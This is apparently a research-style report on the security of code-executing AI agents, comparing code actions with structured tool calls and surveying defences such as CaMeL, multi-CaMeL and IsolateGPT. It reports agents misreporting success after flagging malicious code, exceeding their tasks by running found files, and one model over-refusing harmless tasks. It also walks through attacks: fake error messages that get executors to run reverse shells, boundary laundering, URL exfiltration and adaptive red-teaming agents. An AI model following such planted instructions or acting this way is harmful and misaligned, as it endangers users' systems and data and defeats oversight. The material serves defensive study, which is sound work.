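In the code-as-action design, the model in the first section's spreadsheet agent writes one Python program that does all the calculations and database lookups. The model then writes a summary from the figures the program prints. If the code works the first time, the task takes two model turns.

In the structured design, the company has to write the functions in advance. Suppose there are four: one lists the columns, one computes the total or average of a column, one fetches a customer's orders, and one submits the summary. The model calls one function at a time and reads each result before making the next call. A file with ten numeric columns needs 20 calls for the totals and averages alone. The surrounding program checks each call before running it, for example to confirm that the column exists. If a customer wants a median, the agent can't provide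 one because nobody wrote a function for it.

If the model follows the attacker's instructions in the hostile cell, the code design lets the attacker's code use everything the agent's process can reach, as described in the first section.

In the structured design, the attacker can use four functions. If the third takes a customer number from the model, the model can retrieve another customer's orders, and a type check won't prevent this because the number is valid. If the surrounding program instead fills in the number from the customer's login, the model can't choose another customer.

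The designs also differ in speed. A generated program can loop through every customer number in one run. With structured calls, the model has to request each customer's orders explicitly, so the surrounding program has many chances to detect the pattern or enforce a limit. These checks are little help against an attacker who wants only one record.

One security advantage of code is that the model may never read the hostile text. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that fetches a 10,000-row spreadsheet, filters it in code and shows the model five rows. An instruction in the other 9,995 rows would not reach the model, whereas a structured tool that returned the whole sheet would put it in the prompt. But an attacker who can guess the filter can write a row that passes it.

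### Why developers choose code

Developers mostly choose code for efficiency. With structured calls, every intermediate result passes through the model, which may have to copy it into the next call. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent downloads a meeting transcript and attaches it to a customer record. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a two-hour meeting. A program can store the transcript in a variable and attach it without passing it through the model. Programs can also repeat a step or choose between steps without calling the model each time.

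CodeAct, an early general-purpose version of the design, lets a model act by writing Python and revise its code after seeing the results. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), which introduced CodeAct, reports success rates up to 20 percentage points higher and up to 30% fewer actions than with text or JSON. These figures are the best cases, and the models tested are now old.

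The most widely quoted savings come from companies that promote the design. Anthropic gives a worked example, not a benchmark, in which code cuts token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. Much of the saving comes from loading only the tool descriptions that the task needs, which an agent with structured calls could also do using a search function. Varda and Pai, who describe Cloudflare's version in *Code Mode*, argue that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen far more real code in training, but they give no measurements.

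Cloudflare later applied the design to its own API. According to Cloudflare TV's *Code Mode*, two tools now cover more than 2,500 operations and together take up about 1,000 tokens. The software company WorkOS reports that a Cloudflare presentation gave a saving of 81% on a task involving 31 events. Some organisations now get this design without choosing it, because it is on by default in Cloudflare's portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, according to the company's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

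Four studies from 2026 allow a more independent comparison because each kept the models and tasks the same and changed how the agent acts. They are *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai), *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues), *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell), and *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues).

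| Study | Test | Task success | Cost of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai | 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, three open-weight models | Structured to code: 85.7% to 99.2% (Qwen), 86.6% to 89.1% (Gemma), 36.1% to 55.5% (Nemotron) | 70–90% fewer tokens |
| Patel and colleagues | 309 function-calling tasks, 14 models | Average of 78.6% structured and 77.0% code; code equal or better for 11 models | Cheaper than structured calls above about 26 simultaneous calls |
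| Yang and colleagues | Computing tasks and software repairs with Claude Code and Codex | Differences of under 3 points | Cheaper in three of four combinations, significantly in two |
| Felendler and colleagues | Tasks on 10 real MCP servers, three GPT models | Similar, but lower on some tasks that used three servers | Fewer tokens and turns, usually less time |

Code usually saves tokens, but its effect on success depends on the model. In Rai's study, Gemma's gain from using code could have been due to chance. Success also depended on whether the model was told what each function returns. Without that information, Nemotron's success rate with code fell to 16%, well below its rate with structured calls. In the study by Patel and colleagues, code had a lower average than structured calls, largely because three OpenAI models wrote the symbol for a line break where the code needed a real one,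 which made their longer programs fail. The functions in that test only returned their own arguments, so it measured whether models can write correct calls more than whether they can finish a task.

Felendler and colleagues found that structured calls suit tasks where the next step depends on judging the last result, such as summarising a long discussion. An agent that writes a program has to decide on its loops and conditions before running it. The study by Yang and colleagues is the least relevant to security because the ordinary versions of both agents already had a shell, so it compares two ways of running almost any code.

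### How much do structured calls restrict?

The main argument for structured calls is that a company can list everything the agent can do. The company can review each function, restrict its arguments and set a policy for it, such as a limit of one customer per session. In the strictest design that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so an injection in a result can't influence it. The spreadsheet agent couldn't work this way because it has to read the column names before it can ask for a total.

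In a looser version, the model fixes its sequence of calls before it reads any untrusted data. The hostile cell could then no longer add a call, but it could still change what goes into the planned ones, such as the text of the summary.

Much of this control disappears when a function accepts a command, a query or a file path. Both Semantic Kernel attacks, through the hotel search and the file download, started with a well-formed tool call. The spreadsheet company might replace its order function with one that accepts any database query, to avoid writing a new function for every question. An attacker would then have almost the same access to the database as in the Python version.

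Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful result. If the company gives the agent an email function, the agent could look up a customer's order history and email it to a stranger. A policy that checks each function separately would approve both calls because each is routine. To stop the leak, the company needs a rule about where the email's contents came from.

### Code that can call only approved functions

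Developers can restrict code much as they restrict tools. In the Cloudflare design that Varda and Pai describe, the agent software turns each MCP tool into a TypeScript function. The model's program runs in an isolate, a small separate JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds and that the agent can discard after use. The program has no general network access. When it calls one of the functions, the request goes to the agent's supervising program, which holds the access keys and contacts the tool.

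This lets the model write loops and keeps much of the control that structured calls offer, because the supervising program can apply a policy to each request. Varda and Pai say that the model can't write code that leaks the keys, which is true as long as the isolation holds. But an attacker may not need a key. If the order function accepts any customer number, a hostile program can call it for every customer, and the supervising program will add the key each time.

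Whether the program is cut off from the network also depends on which functions it can call. Varda and Pai's example connects the agent to a documentation server with four functions, one of which fetches any web address. A hostile program could probably send data out by putting it in the address, much as Meged did with requests to Hugging Face.

Another option is to restrict the language. An interpreter can leave out imports, so a program can't load the module that starts a shell. It can also remove access to the links between classes that the attack on Semantic Kernel used. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest a language that also limits every loop, so a program can't run forever. Restricted versions of full languages have a history of escapes, which a later section covers.

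### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a restricted version of Python with an interpreter that tracks where data came from. Applied to the spreadsheet task, it would work roughly like this:

1. A privileged model receives the company's request and writes the program. It never sees the contents of the file.
2. The interpreter runs the program. If the program needs to know what some untrusted text means, for instance whether a comment mentions a late delivery, it passes the text to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
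3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and keeps the labels as the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these policies are ordinary Python functions.

This is taint tracking while the program runs, and it continues through the model call because CaMeL can label everything the quarantined model returns as untrusted. The hostile cell may cause a wrong answer about late deliveries, but it can't add code to the program. The labels also help with the email problem, because a policy can block sending order data to an address that came from the file.

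The drawback is that the privileged model must write its program without seeing the data. Even the column headers are text from a customer, so the quarantined model might have to identify the price column, and the program would have to handle a wrong answer.

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks and on prompt injections. They attribute many of the failures to its default policy, which blocks any call whose arguments depend on untrusted data. For example, it would block a lookup of an order number taken from the customer's file, even if the number was correct. The model would probably have failed some of the tasks without CaMeL, so the 67% doesn't directly measure how much the security reduces task completion.

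CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it does assume that the user's request is honest. It also doesn't check the final answer, so a summary could still repeat an attacker's instruction to the person reading it. Data can also leak indirectly. If a secret number determines how many times a program fetches a web page, anyone who can read that website's logs can count the visits and learn the number.

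*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further holes in CaMeL's defences. It compares CaMeL with an agent written in a smaller language that has a formally verified interpreter. That agent was tested only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and some kinds of task needed weaker defences. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time and can't easily express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every session it opens.

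AgentDojo is also becoming less useful for judging such defences. *APPA* (2026) reports that frontier models now resist all of AgentDojo's standard injections without any defence. An attack success rate of zero on those injections therefore can't show that CaMeL protects a recent model.

Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL's quarantined model effectively doubles the number of model calls compared with an ordinary agent, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The time estimate uses GPT-4's response times, so it may not hold for newer models. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of them. Tallam and Miller suggest using ordinary parsers instead of the quarantined model when data has a fixed format, and reusing plans for common requests. In their internal tests, these changes cut token use and delays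 by up to half. The spreadsheet agent could benefit, because ordinary code can read a column of numbers without the quarantined model.

### Has anyone measured the difference in security?

Rai's study comes closest to answering this question, but it was a small test on one model and six tasks. Rai planted instructions in tool results and checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded in about 16 of 108 runs with structured calls and 10 of 108 with code, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one style of attack worked. Rai also checked for harm only in the simulated company's records, so the test would have missed one of the main extra risks of code, which is that a program could read files on the machine running it.

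A third version of Rai's agent used a separate model to choose a few tools for each task before the main model wrote any code. No attack succeeded in 108 runs, mostly because the agent had only two or three tools and usually lacked the ones the attacker needed. This suggests that which functions the agent can call matters more than the format of the call. However, an attacker can also manipulate the selection. In another test, a selector of this kind chose a tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description included an instruction to select it for every task.

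Felendler and colleagues built four attacks on an agent with access to a database of users and door permissions. They list two as working against both code and structured tool calls, and two as working only against code. In one of the code-only attacks, a database tool returns an error message with an instruction to create an administrator, and the agent does so when it rewrites its program. In the other, a hostile tool returns the wrong person's passkey, and the agent then looks up the doors that this passkey opens.

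Probably neither attack needs code. An agent that uses structured calls also reads error messages, and it could follow the same instruction if it has a function for creating users. It would have no obvious way to spot the wrong passkey either. Felendler and colleagues give no success rates for either design, and they tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They do show that an attacker can cause serious harm through approved functions alone, without escaping the sandbox.

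None of these studies isolates the effect of the action format on security. Changing how an agent acts can also change the format of the results it receives. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that injections succeed substantially more often when tools return free text than when they return JSON or another structured format. A generated program can print any text, while a structured tool often returns JSON, so a difference in security between the two could come from the result format rather than the action format. A fair test would give a code-writing agent and a tool-calling agent the same functions, permissions and result format, and would count attacks on the interpreter as well as misuse of the functions.

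## What happens when one agent runs code from another?

An agent that runs code for other agents will usually run what they send it, even if the request began as text on a malicious web page. Many systems now divide a task among several agents, each with its own prompt and tools. An attacker's text can then pass through two or three models before any code runs, and the agent that runs the code may have no record of where the request came from.

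### How agents divide the work

A common arrangement has four roles. A planner, often called an orchestrator, receives the user's request and decides which agent acts next. A reader fetches files and web pages, a coder writes programs, and an executor runs them. The executor may be a model with an interpreter, or an ordinary program that runs any code it receives.

Suppose the spreadsheet company splits its agent this way and a customer again uploads a file with a hostile cell:

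1. The planner asks the reader to describe the file.
2. The reader opens the file, and the attacker's text enters the system. At this point the surrounding program still knows which words came from the customer.
3. The reader's model writes a report. It mixes its own description of the columns with a claim from the cell, for example that the file needs a certain conversion script. Unless the program has recorded the source separately, the claim now looks like the reader's own finding.
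4. The planner turns the report into a task and asks the coder for the script.
5. The executor receives the script with a request from the planner and runs it.

By the last step, the request looks just like one the company itself had prompted. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes this as a general problem. Each message may be valid on its own, but the run becomes unsafe if a summary or a delegation drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on.

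The executor errs by treating everything in another agent's message as an instruction from the system, partly because of how developers connect agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which one agent calls another as a tool, and the called agent treats the caller as its user. This makes sense for the task itself, since the planner has the authority to assign work. But the planner's message may also repeat part of a web page, and the page's author has no such authority. If the executor follows instructions from the page, it is a confused deputy, like the spreadsheet agent with its database credential.

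### The fake-error experiments

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how easily this can happen. The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. In AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: a planner that keeps a written record of progress (Magentic-One), a planner that keeps no such record (Selector), and a fixed order of turns (Round-Robin).

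The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a file. The attacker had put hostile code in the file, after a fake error message to make it seem that the file could only be viewed by executing it. The reader agent passed this on as its result, and the planner sent the file to the executor. The code was a reverse shell, which would have given the attacker control of the machine. To avoid damage, the researchers changed the executor to record the attempt and stop.

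The attack works because planners rely on status reports. If a file won't open, a useful planner looks for another way to open it, and the fake error supplies one.

In the main version of the attack, the system visited a web page that led it to download the hostile file. The table shows how often the code would have run across three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials of each combination. The last row shows what happened when the user openly asked the system to open a reverse shell.

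| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, average of all frameworks | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

GPT-4o never ran the hostile code when a user asked it to directly, but on every framework it ran the code in more than half of the trials when the request came as an error report from another agent. A model's refusals in conversation therefore don't reliably predict what it will do when working with other agents.

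Triedman and colleagues summarise the web attack as succeeding 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. That range understates its success on AutoGen, where the figures for individual models average 67% to 77%. The researchers seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files. The attack succeeded less often when a single page held both the fake error and the code (about 20% on AutoGen) or when the page was only a screenshot (about 30%). On CrewAI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data, which took more steps. With GPT-4o in every role, the theft succeeded in 37% of trials from a local file and 27% from the web.

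For comparison, they tried three known prompt-injection templates, which almost never worked. They conclude that their attack is a new kind, separate from indirect prompt injection, because it targets the messages that coordinate agents. That distinction seems overstated, because a fake error in a file is still text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The comparison mostly shows that a plausible error works better than three older templates.

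It is also unclear how much splitting the work between agents contributed to the attack's success. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the interaction between agents to see whether an attack still works, but Triedman and colleagues didn't test their attack on a lone agent that could both read and execute files. It might well have worked, because Tenet's fake Sentry reports used a similar disguise and fooled individual coding agents.

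### Why one refusal doesn't stop the system

Planners are supposed to work around failed steps, and they can treat a refusal as just another failed step. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the executor ran it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the planner. The planner never received the warnings and ordered the coding agent to run the code.

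Another AutoGen system was asked only to describe a harmless file. After doing so, it explored the folder, found one of the researchers' hostile files and ran it. Triedman and colleagues describe these cases without counting them, so the cases show that a refusal can fail this way, but not how often.

A developer could make the surrounding program halt the whole run whenever any agent refuses. How much this would disrupt harmless work depends on how often agents refuse it. In one benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled well-known security tests. Halting on every refusal would have made that system nearly useless. Halting only when an agent specifically reports malicious code would be more practical, as long as the report goes to the program and doesn't depend on a planner passing it on.

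### Is the framework to blame?

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The two versions used the same instructions, models and tools, and each had a planner, an agent that read financial news and an agent that managed share portfolios. The team carried out nine attacks on each. It concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and that neither framework was itself vulnerable.

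Two of the attacks used the portfolio agent's code interpreter, which was meant for drawing charts. The attacker was an ordinary user who could talk only to the planner, but the planner forwarded requests that named the portfolio agent. In one attack, the interpreter read credential files in a folder it shared with the host machine. In the other, it contacted the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up details of their own machine, and obtained a token for the assistant's cloud account.

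These results are good evidence that switching frameworks won't repair an unsafe design. They are weaker evidence of how much protection a framework's defaults give, because Unit 42 reports no success rates and gave both versions the same weaknesses. Its parent company also sells protection for agents, which it recommends in the same article. The choice of framework made a large difference in the Triedman tests, where the local-file attack succeeded in about 3% of trials on MetaGPT and about 60% on AutoGen. But the web attack still succeeded 90% of the time on MetaGPT with GPT-4o.

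### Do newer models resist?

The models in the Triedman study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated its code-execution tests on 2026 models. Two newer studies cover related attacks.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a CrewAI team, which the Triedman study did not do. Both were given the same tasks, tools and models, then exposed to hostile web pages. In one attack, which closely resembles the fake file error, a shop's checkout fails, a forum post offers a false fix, and the agents upload the user's login tokens to the attacker. In each of the three attacks, the team was much more vulnerable than the single agent in at least one combination of model and settings, but resistance depended mostly on the model.

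The third attack tricks two agents into handing a task back and forth until the run crashes. It succeeded in 80% of trials on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. The attack can't work on a single agent, so the 80% doesn't measure how much more vulnerable a team is to the same threat. The crash comes from how CrewAI tracks unfinished delegations, so the flaw is partly in the framework. Extra safety instructions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% on one model, but helped the others much less.

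Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark from the previous section, by dividing its tools among several agents. With no added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, while Claude Fable 5 followed 1.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.6% and GPT-4.1 36.1%. Recent models therefore seem much better at resisting known injections, although an attacker who adapts to the model would probably succeed more often. Neither study tried to make an executor run hostile code.

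### Carrying the origin with each message

Since the origin gets lost on the way to the executor, one remedy is to send it along. CaMeL already labels data with its source inside one agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In their demonstration, which used GPT-5.2, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack:

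1. The planner's program calls a database agent and stores the result in a variable. No privileged model has read it, so a hostile instruction in the database has had no effect yet.
2. A quarantined model summarises the result.
3. The planner's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks a notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent's privileged model reads the whole sentence as its user's request, including the hostile instruction. It writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

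Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the attacker still added a line to a program that ran. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that if an agent can use a tool's result in its message to another agent, some ordinary request will lead it to do so, and the second agent's plan will then depend on untrusted data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-off into an instruction, which the receiving model reads, and data in named variables, which the receiving program can use without showing them to its privileged model. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their source labels. In the AgentDojo tests, multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, while separate CaMeL agents let through about 0.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 and 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all by boundary laundering.

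Most of the drop in task success comes from CaMeL itself. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, running each agent under CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The split hand-off lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Even so, multi-CaMeL wouldn't necessarily protect an executor. It prevents untrusted data from adding steps to the plan, but if the plan already includes running a script from the data part, an attacker who controls the script can run any code. The executor would need a policy that rejects code labeled untrusted, and the tests used no such policies. A strict policy would also block a lot of normal work, because a coder that has read a customer's column headings produces code influenced by that customer. The company could allow such code to run only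 where it has no credentials or network access.

*SafeFlow* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole system. It tracks untrusted information through messages and delegated tasks, and holds back a risky action until it has checked the path from the information's source to that action. In any such design, the surrounding program has to attach the labels that record where information came from, because a model may leave out a source, especially if the hostile text contains an instruction to do so.

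### Typed hand-offs and IsolateGPT

A typed hand-off restricts what one agent can send another, for example to a date or a whole number. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for assistants that use apps from different developers. Each app runs in its own process with its own model and memory, and apps can communicate only through a central hub. The component that passes messages contains no language model, so a prompt injection can't influence it. Every app declares the format of its requests and replies, and the system drops messages that don't fit. It asks the user before passing on the rest, unless the user has already given permission.

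In a version without isolation, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, each with a warning, and the rest failed without involving the user. How many of the 7.6% would succeed depends on how people respond to the warnings, and Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the version without isolation, and it took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of queries. The delay was much greater when a query used several apps.

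| Type of query | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that work together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

The test system granted permissions automatically, so these times don't include waiting for a person to answer, but they do include starting every app from scratch, which would happen less often in normal use. On a sample of queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4, so the exact times and prices are out of date, but the extra planning for each app would slow a newer model too.

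Types help least when the message is code, because a whole program fits the type "text" and a format check would pass both hostile and harmless scripts. The company could instead let the planner send only the name of a reviewed script and its settings, which turns the hand-off into a structured tool call. IsolateGPT also isn't designed to stop an attack inside a single app, so the hub can't intervene if one app both reads web pages and runs code.

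### Checking again at the executor

The executor is the last place to stop hostile code. Unit 42 advises that tools should never implicitly trust their inputs, even when a seemingly harmless agent calls them. For an executor, this means checking the code and comparing the action with the user's original request, which the executor should receive directly, not in the planner's words. In the Triedman attack, the user asked to see a file but the planner asked the executor to run it, a difference that a check with access to both requests could have caught.

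This comparison works less well when the user's request is broad. In Malla and Siby's checkout attack, the user had asked the agents to look online for known fixes and apply them if anything went wrong. The false fix matched that request, so the check would also have needed information about the advice's source, which was a stranger's forum post.

Giving each agent separate privileges limits the damage if hostile code runs. OWASP recommends giving agents only the rights they need and checking that the user behind a request is allowed to perform the requested action. Both of Unit 42's interpreter attacks relied on access that drawing a chart doesn't require.

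But giving each agent different rights doesn't help much if any other agent can ask it to use them. The reader in the Triedman attack couldn't execute anything, so the attacker got the executor to do it. Malla and Siby gave control of saved passwords to a single agent, and one of their attacks gets that agent to enter them on a fake login page at another agent's request. Rights should therefore depend on the task as well as the agent. An executor working on material from a stranger's web page could run without the credentials it gets when it runs the company's own scripts.

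Authenticating the sender doesn't solve this problem. A digital signature can prove that a message came from the planner and that nobody changed it on the way, which helps against an impostor or a compromised network. But in the fake-error attack, every agent was genuine and nobody tampered with a message. The reader accurately reported what was in the file, and the planner did ask the executor to run it. Even if both had signed their messages, the executor would have verified the signatures and run the attacker's code.

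## How readily do agents run risky or harmful code?

In tests from 2024 and 2025, several widely used agents ran more than half of the risky code that researchers asked them to run. Newer models are much harder to steer with planted text, but a model that resists it can still do badly on something else such tests measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report published with the model, includes tests in Claude Code and in tasks where the model operates a computer, all without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and Anthropic says it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

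### What the tests measure

Studies often merge four quantities, which the spreadsheet agent can illustrate.

| Quantity | Example | Usual way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | A customer asks for a program that steals passwords | A second model, or a search for phrases such as "I can't assist", decides whether the agent declined |
| Noticing that supplied code is risky | A customer asks the agent to run a script that deletes a system file | The share of scripts the agent declines to run |
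| Resisting injected instructions | An innocent customer's file contains an attacker's instructions | The share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted |
| Completing the harmful action | Any of the above | A check of the machine afterwards, for instance to see whether the file still exists |

An agent can recognise malicious code and still fail to stop the attack, as some of the CrewAI agents in the previous section did.

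### RedCode

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that runs agents' code and checks the results. The models it tested are now old, so the rates it reported are mainly of historical interest, but later studies reuse its test cases.

The execution test has 25 scenarios in eight domains, including file systems, operating systems, websites and program logic. Twelve scenarios come from earlier work on agent safety and 13 from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers prepared 30 Python programs for each scenario and translated the programs for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, for a total of 1,350 programs. GPT-4 then described each program in ordinary language, once briefly and once step by step, which brought the number of prompts to 4,050, including the programs themselves. The agents worked in disposable containers, and a script recorded each result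 as a rejection, an execution failure or a successful attack.

Across 19 combinations of model and agent framework, agents most often refused operations that could damage the operating system or expose its files. They seldom refused to run buggy code, such as a program that encrypts passwords badly. Guo and colleagues consider this a serious risk, but some of these cases are very mild. In one scenario, the program lacks a default case, and in another it returns the first of two duplicate entries. Developers routinely run such code to find the bug, so an agent that refused would be little use. The results for each domain are therefore more informative than the overall success rate.

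An agent using GPT-4 was also less likely to refuse an operation, and more likely to complete it, when the request described it in ordinary language than when the request supplied it as code. Guo and colleagues suggest that the risk is harder to recognise before the agent has turned the description into a program.

Their second test, on writing malware, seems to show the opposite. Each of its 160 prompts gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. Most models refused few of these prompts, although they had refused ordinary-language requests for malware in earlier benchmarks. GPT-4 refused 14%, while Claude Opus refused 99%. Perhaps the harm is easier to recognize in a two-line script that deletes the password file than in a half-written function, which looks like a programming exercise.

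The execution test's scoring script looked for phrases of refusal before it checked the machine, so it would have counted an agent that deleted a file and then apologised as having refused. It also counted commands that the agent's own software had blocked as refusals. OpenCodeInterpreter, the safest of the three frameworks in this test, had such blocks built in, so not all of its refusals show that a model noticed a danger.

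### An attacker that learns from failure

RedCode's prompts are fixed, but a real attacker can change a prompt that fails. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *RedCodeAgent*, an attacking agent that reads the result of each attempt, chooses among known attack methods and records what worked. They used 810 execution cases and assumed that no human approves the code before it runs.

| Target | Success, fixed prompts | Refusal, fixed prompts | Success, adaptive attack | Refusal, adaptive attack |
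|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| Cursor | 62.6% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 4.1% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 4.3% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |

Methods designed to get chatbots past their refusals often did worse than the plain prompts. On OpenCodeInterpreter, one method cut the attack success rate from 55% to 29%. An altered prompt may avoid a refusal and still fail, because the agent also has to write code that does what the attacker wants.

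The attacking agent's advantage could come partly from having more chances. It could take up to 35 steps, while the other methods got at most three rounds. With those retries, the best of them reached 59%. However, 91% of the agent's successes on OpenCodeInterpreter took four steps or fewer, so the extra chances probably don't explain its whole advantage.

MetaGPT has by far the lowest success rate in the table, but it also refused least often. With the fixed prompts, nearly three-quarters of its attempts ended in execution failure. A reader who saw only the success rates would probably mistake it for the most cautious of the five.

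### Harmful code that doesn't run

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to separate caution from incompetence: whether the agent complied, whether its code was harmful, whether the code was free of syntax errors, and whether it ran to the end without an error. Each measure counts only the cases that passed the one before. A language model judged the first two, and the other two involved checking and running the code.

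OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, received each task once, with a limit of 100 steps and no human present. It started with an empty folder, one unfinished malicious file or an unfinished malicious project.

| Starting point | Tasks | Models | Complied | Harmful code | No syntax errors | Ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 182 | 7 | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One file | 100 | 6 | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
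| Several files | 180 | 6 | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

Agents complied more often when the folder already contained malicious code, probably because the task then looked like routine code completion. But when they had only one file to work from, very little of the resulting code ran. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to replace the marked gap in the file. GPT-4.1 complied with 98% of the single-file tasks and wrote harmful code in 88%, but only 7% ran, compared with 44% when it had a whole project to work from. The 7% therefore reflects trouble with an editing tool, and a better tool could let more of the harmful code run without any change in the model.

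The last measure, whether a program finishes without an error, is also an imperfect sign of harm, because a program can finish without doing damage, and spyware meant to keep running may do damage without ever counting as finished. RedCode's check of the machine is better evidence of harm where it is possible.

Counting refusals can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) tested coding agents on system operations and found that counting refusals in their text substantially underestimated the unsafe outcomes when code ran.

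### Why an agent may do what its model refuses

The program that runs an agent may continue after the model refuses a request, whereas in a chat a refusal ends the exchange unless the user tries again. Saha and colleagues found logs in which the model refused and OpenHands then sent its standard message to continue. The model started planning, recast the request as an educational demonstration and expanded that into a complete program over the following steps.

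When prompts openly stated a malicious purpose, six of the seven models produced harmful code more often inside the agent than on their own. Saha and colleagues report that the rate rose by an average factor of 1.6. That figure averages the seven models' individual ratios, so a model with a low starting rate can raise it a lot. Qwen3-235B's rate, for example, rose from 11% to 26%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 54% to 60%. The average rate rose from 31% to 45%, a factor closer to 1.4.

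GPT-4.1 was the exception, falling from 34% to 15%. Its agent often asked for clarification, and in those cases it never wrote the files because nobody answered in the automated test. It had still agreed to help in about 35% of cases, and a real attacker would have answered its questions.

In RedCode's malware test, all nine models also refused less often as agents. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 88% to 31%. But the agents in this test could see a judge's score for their code and revise it, and a refusal scored zero, so refusing counted as a failure that they could retry. Ordinary coding agents don't get such a score, although a test suite that keeps failing might put similar pressure on them.

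A harmful goal can also be hard to detect when it is spread over a session. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) reports that a model that refuses a harmful prompt sent alone may still comply when the same goal is part of an ordinary coding session and no single message contains all of it. The harmful content then appears in a file the agent writes, so a filter that reads only the conversation can miss it.

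An agent's software can also make its model more careful. Saha and colleagues added an instruction to assess the request and the folder before starting work. On the multi-file projects, compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four models but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. All of these projects were malicious, so the test doesn't show how much harmless work the instruction would have blocked.

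### Injection rates for recent models

Anthropic reports some of its injection results by setting and number of attempts, which makes them easier to interpret than a single rate. The figures below come from coverage of its system cards by VentureBeat, TechFeed, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), and from an earlier Decoder report on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

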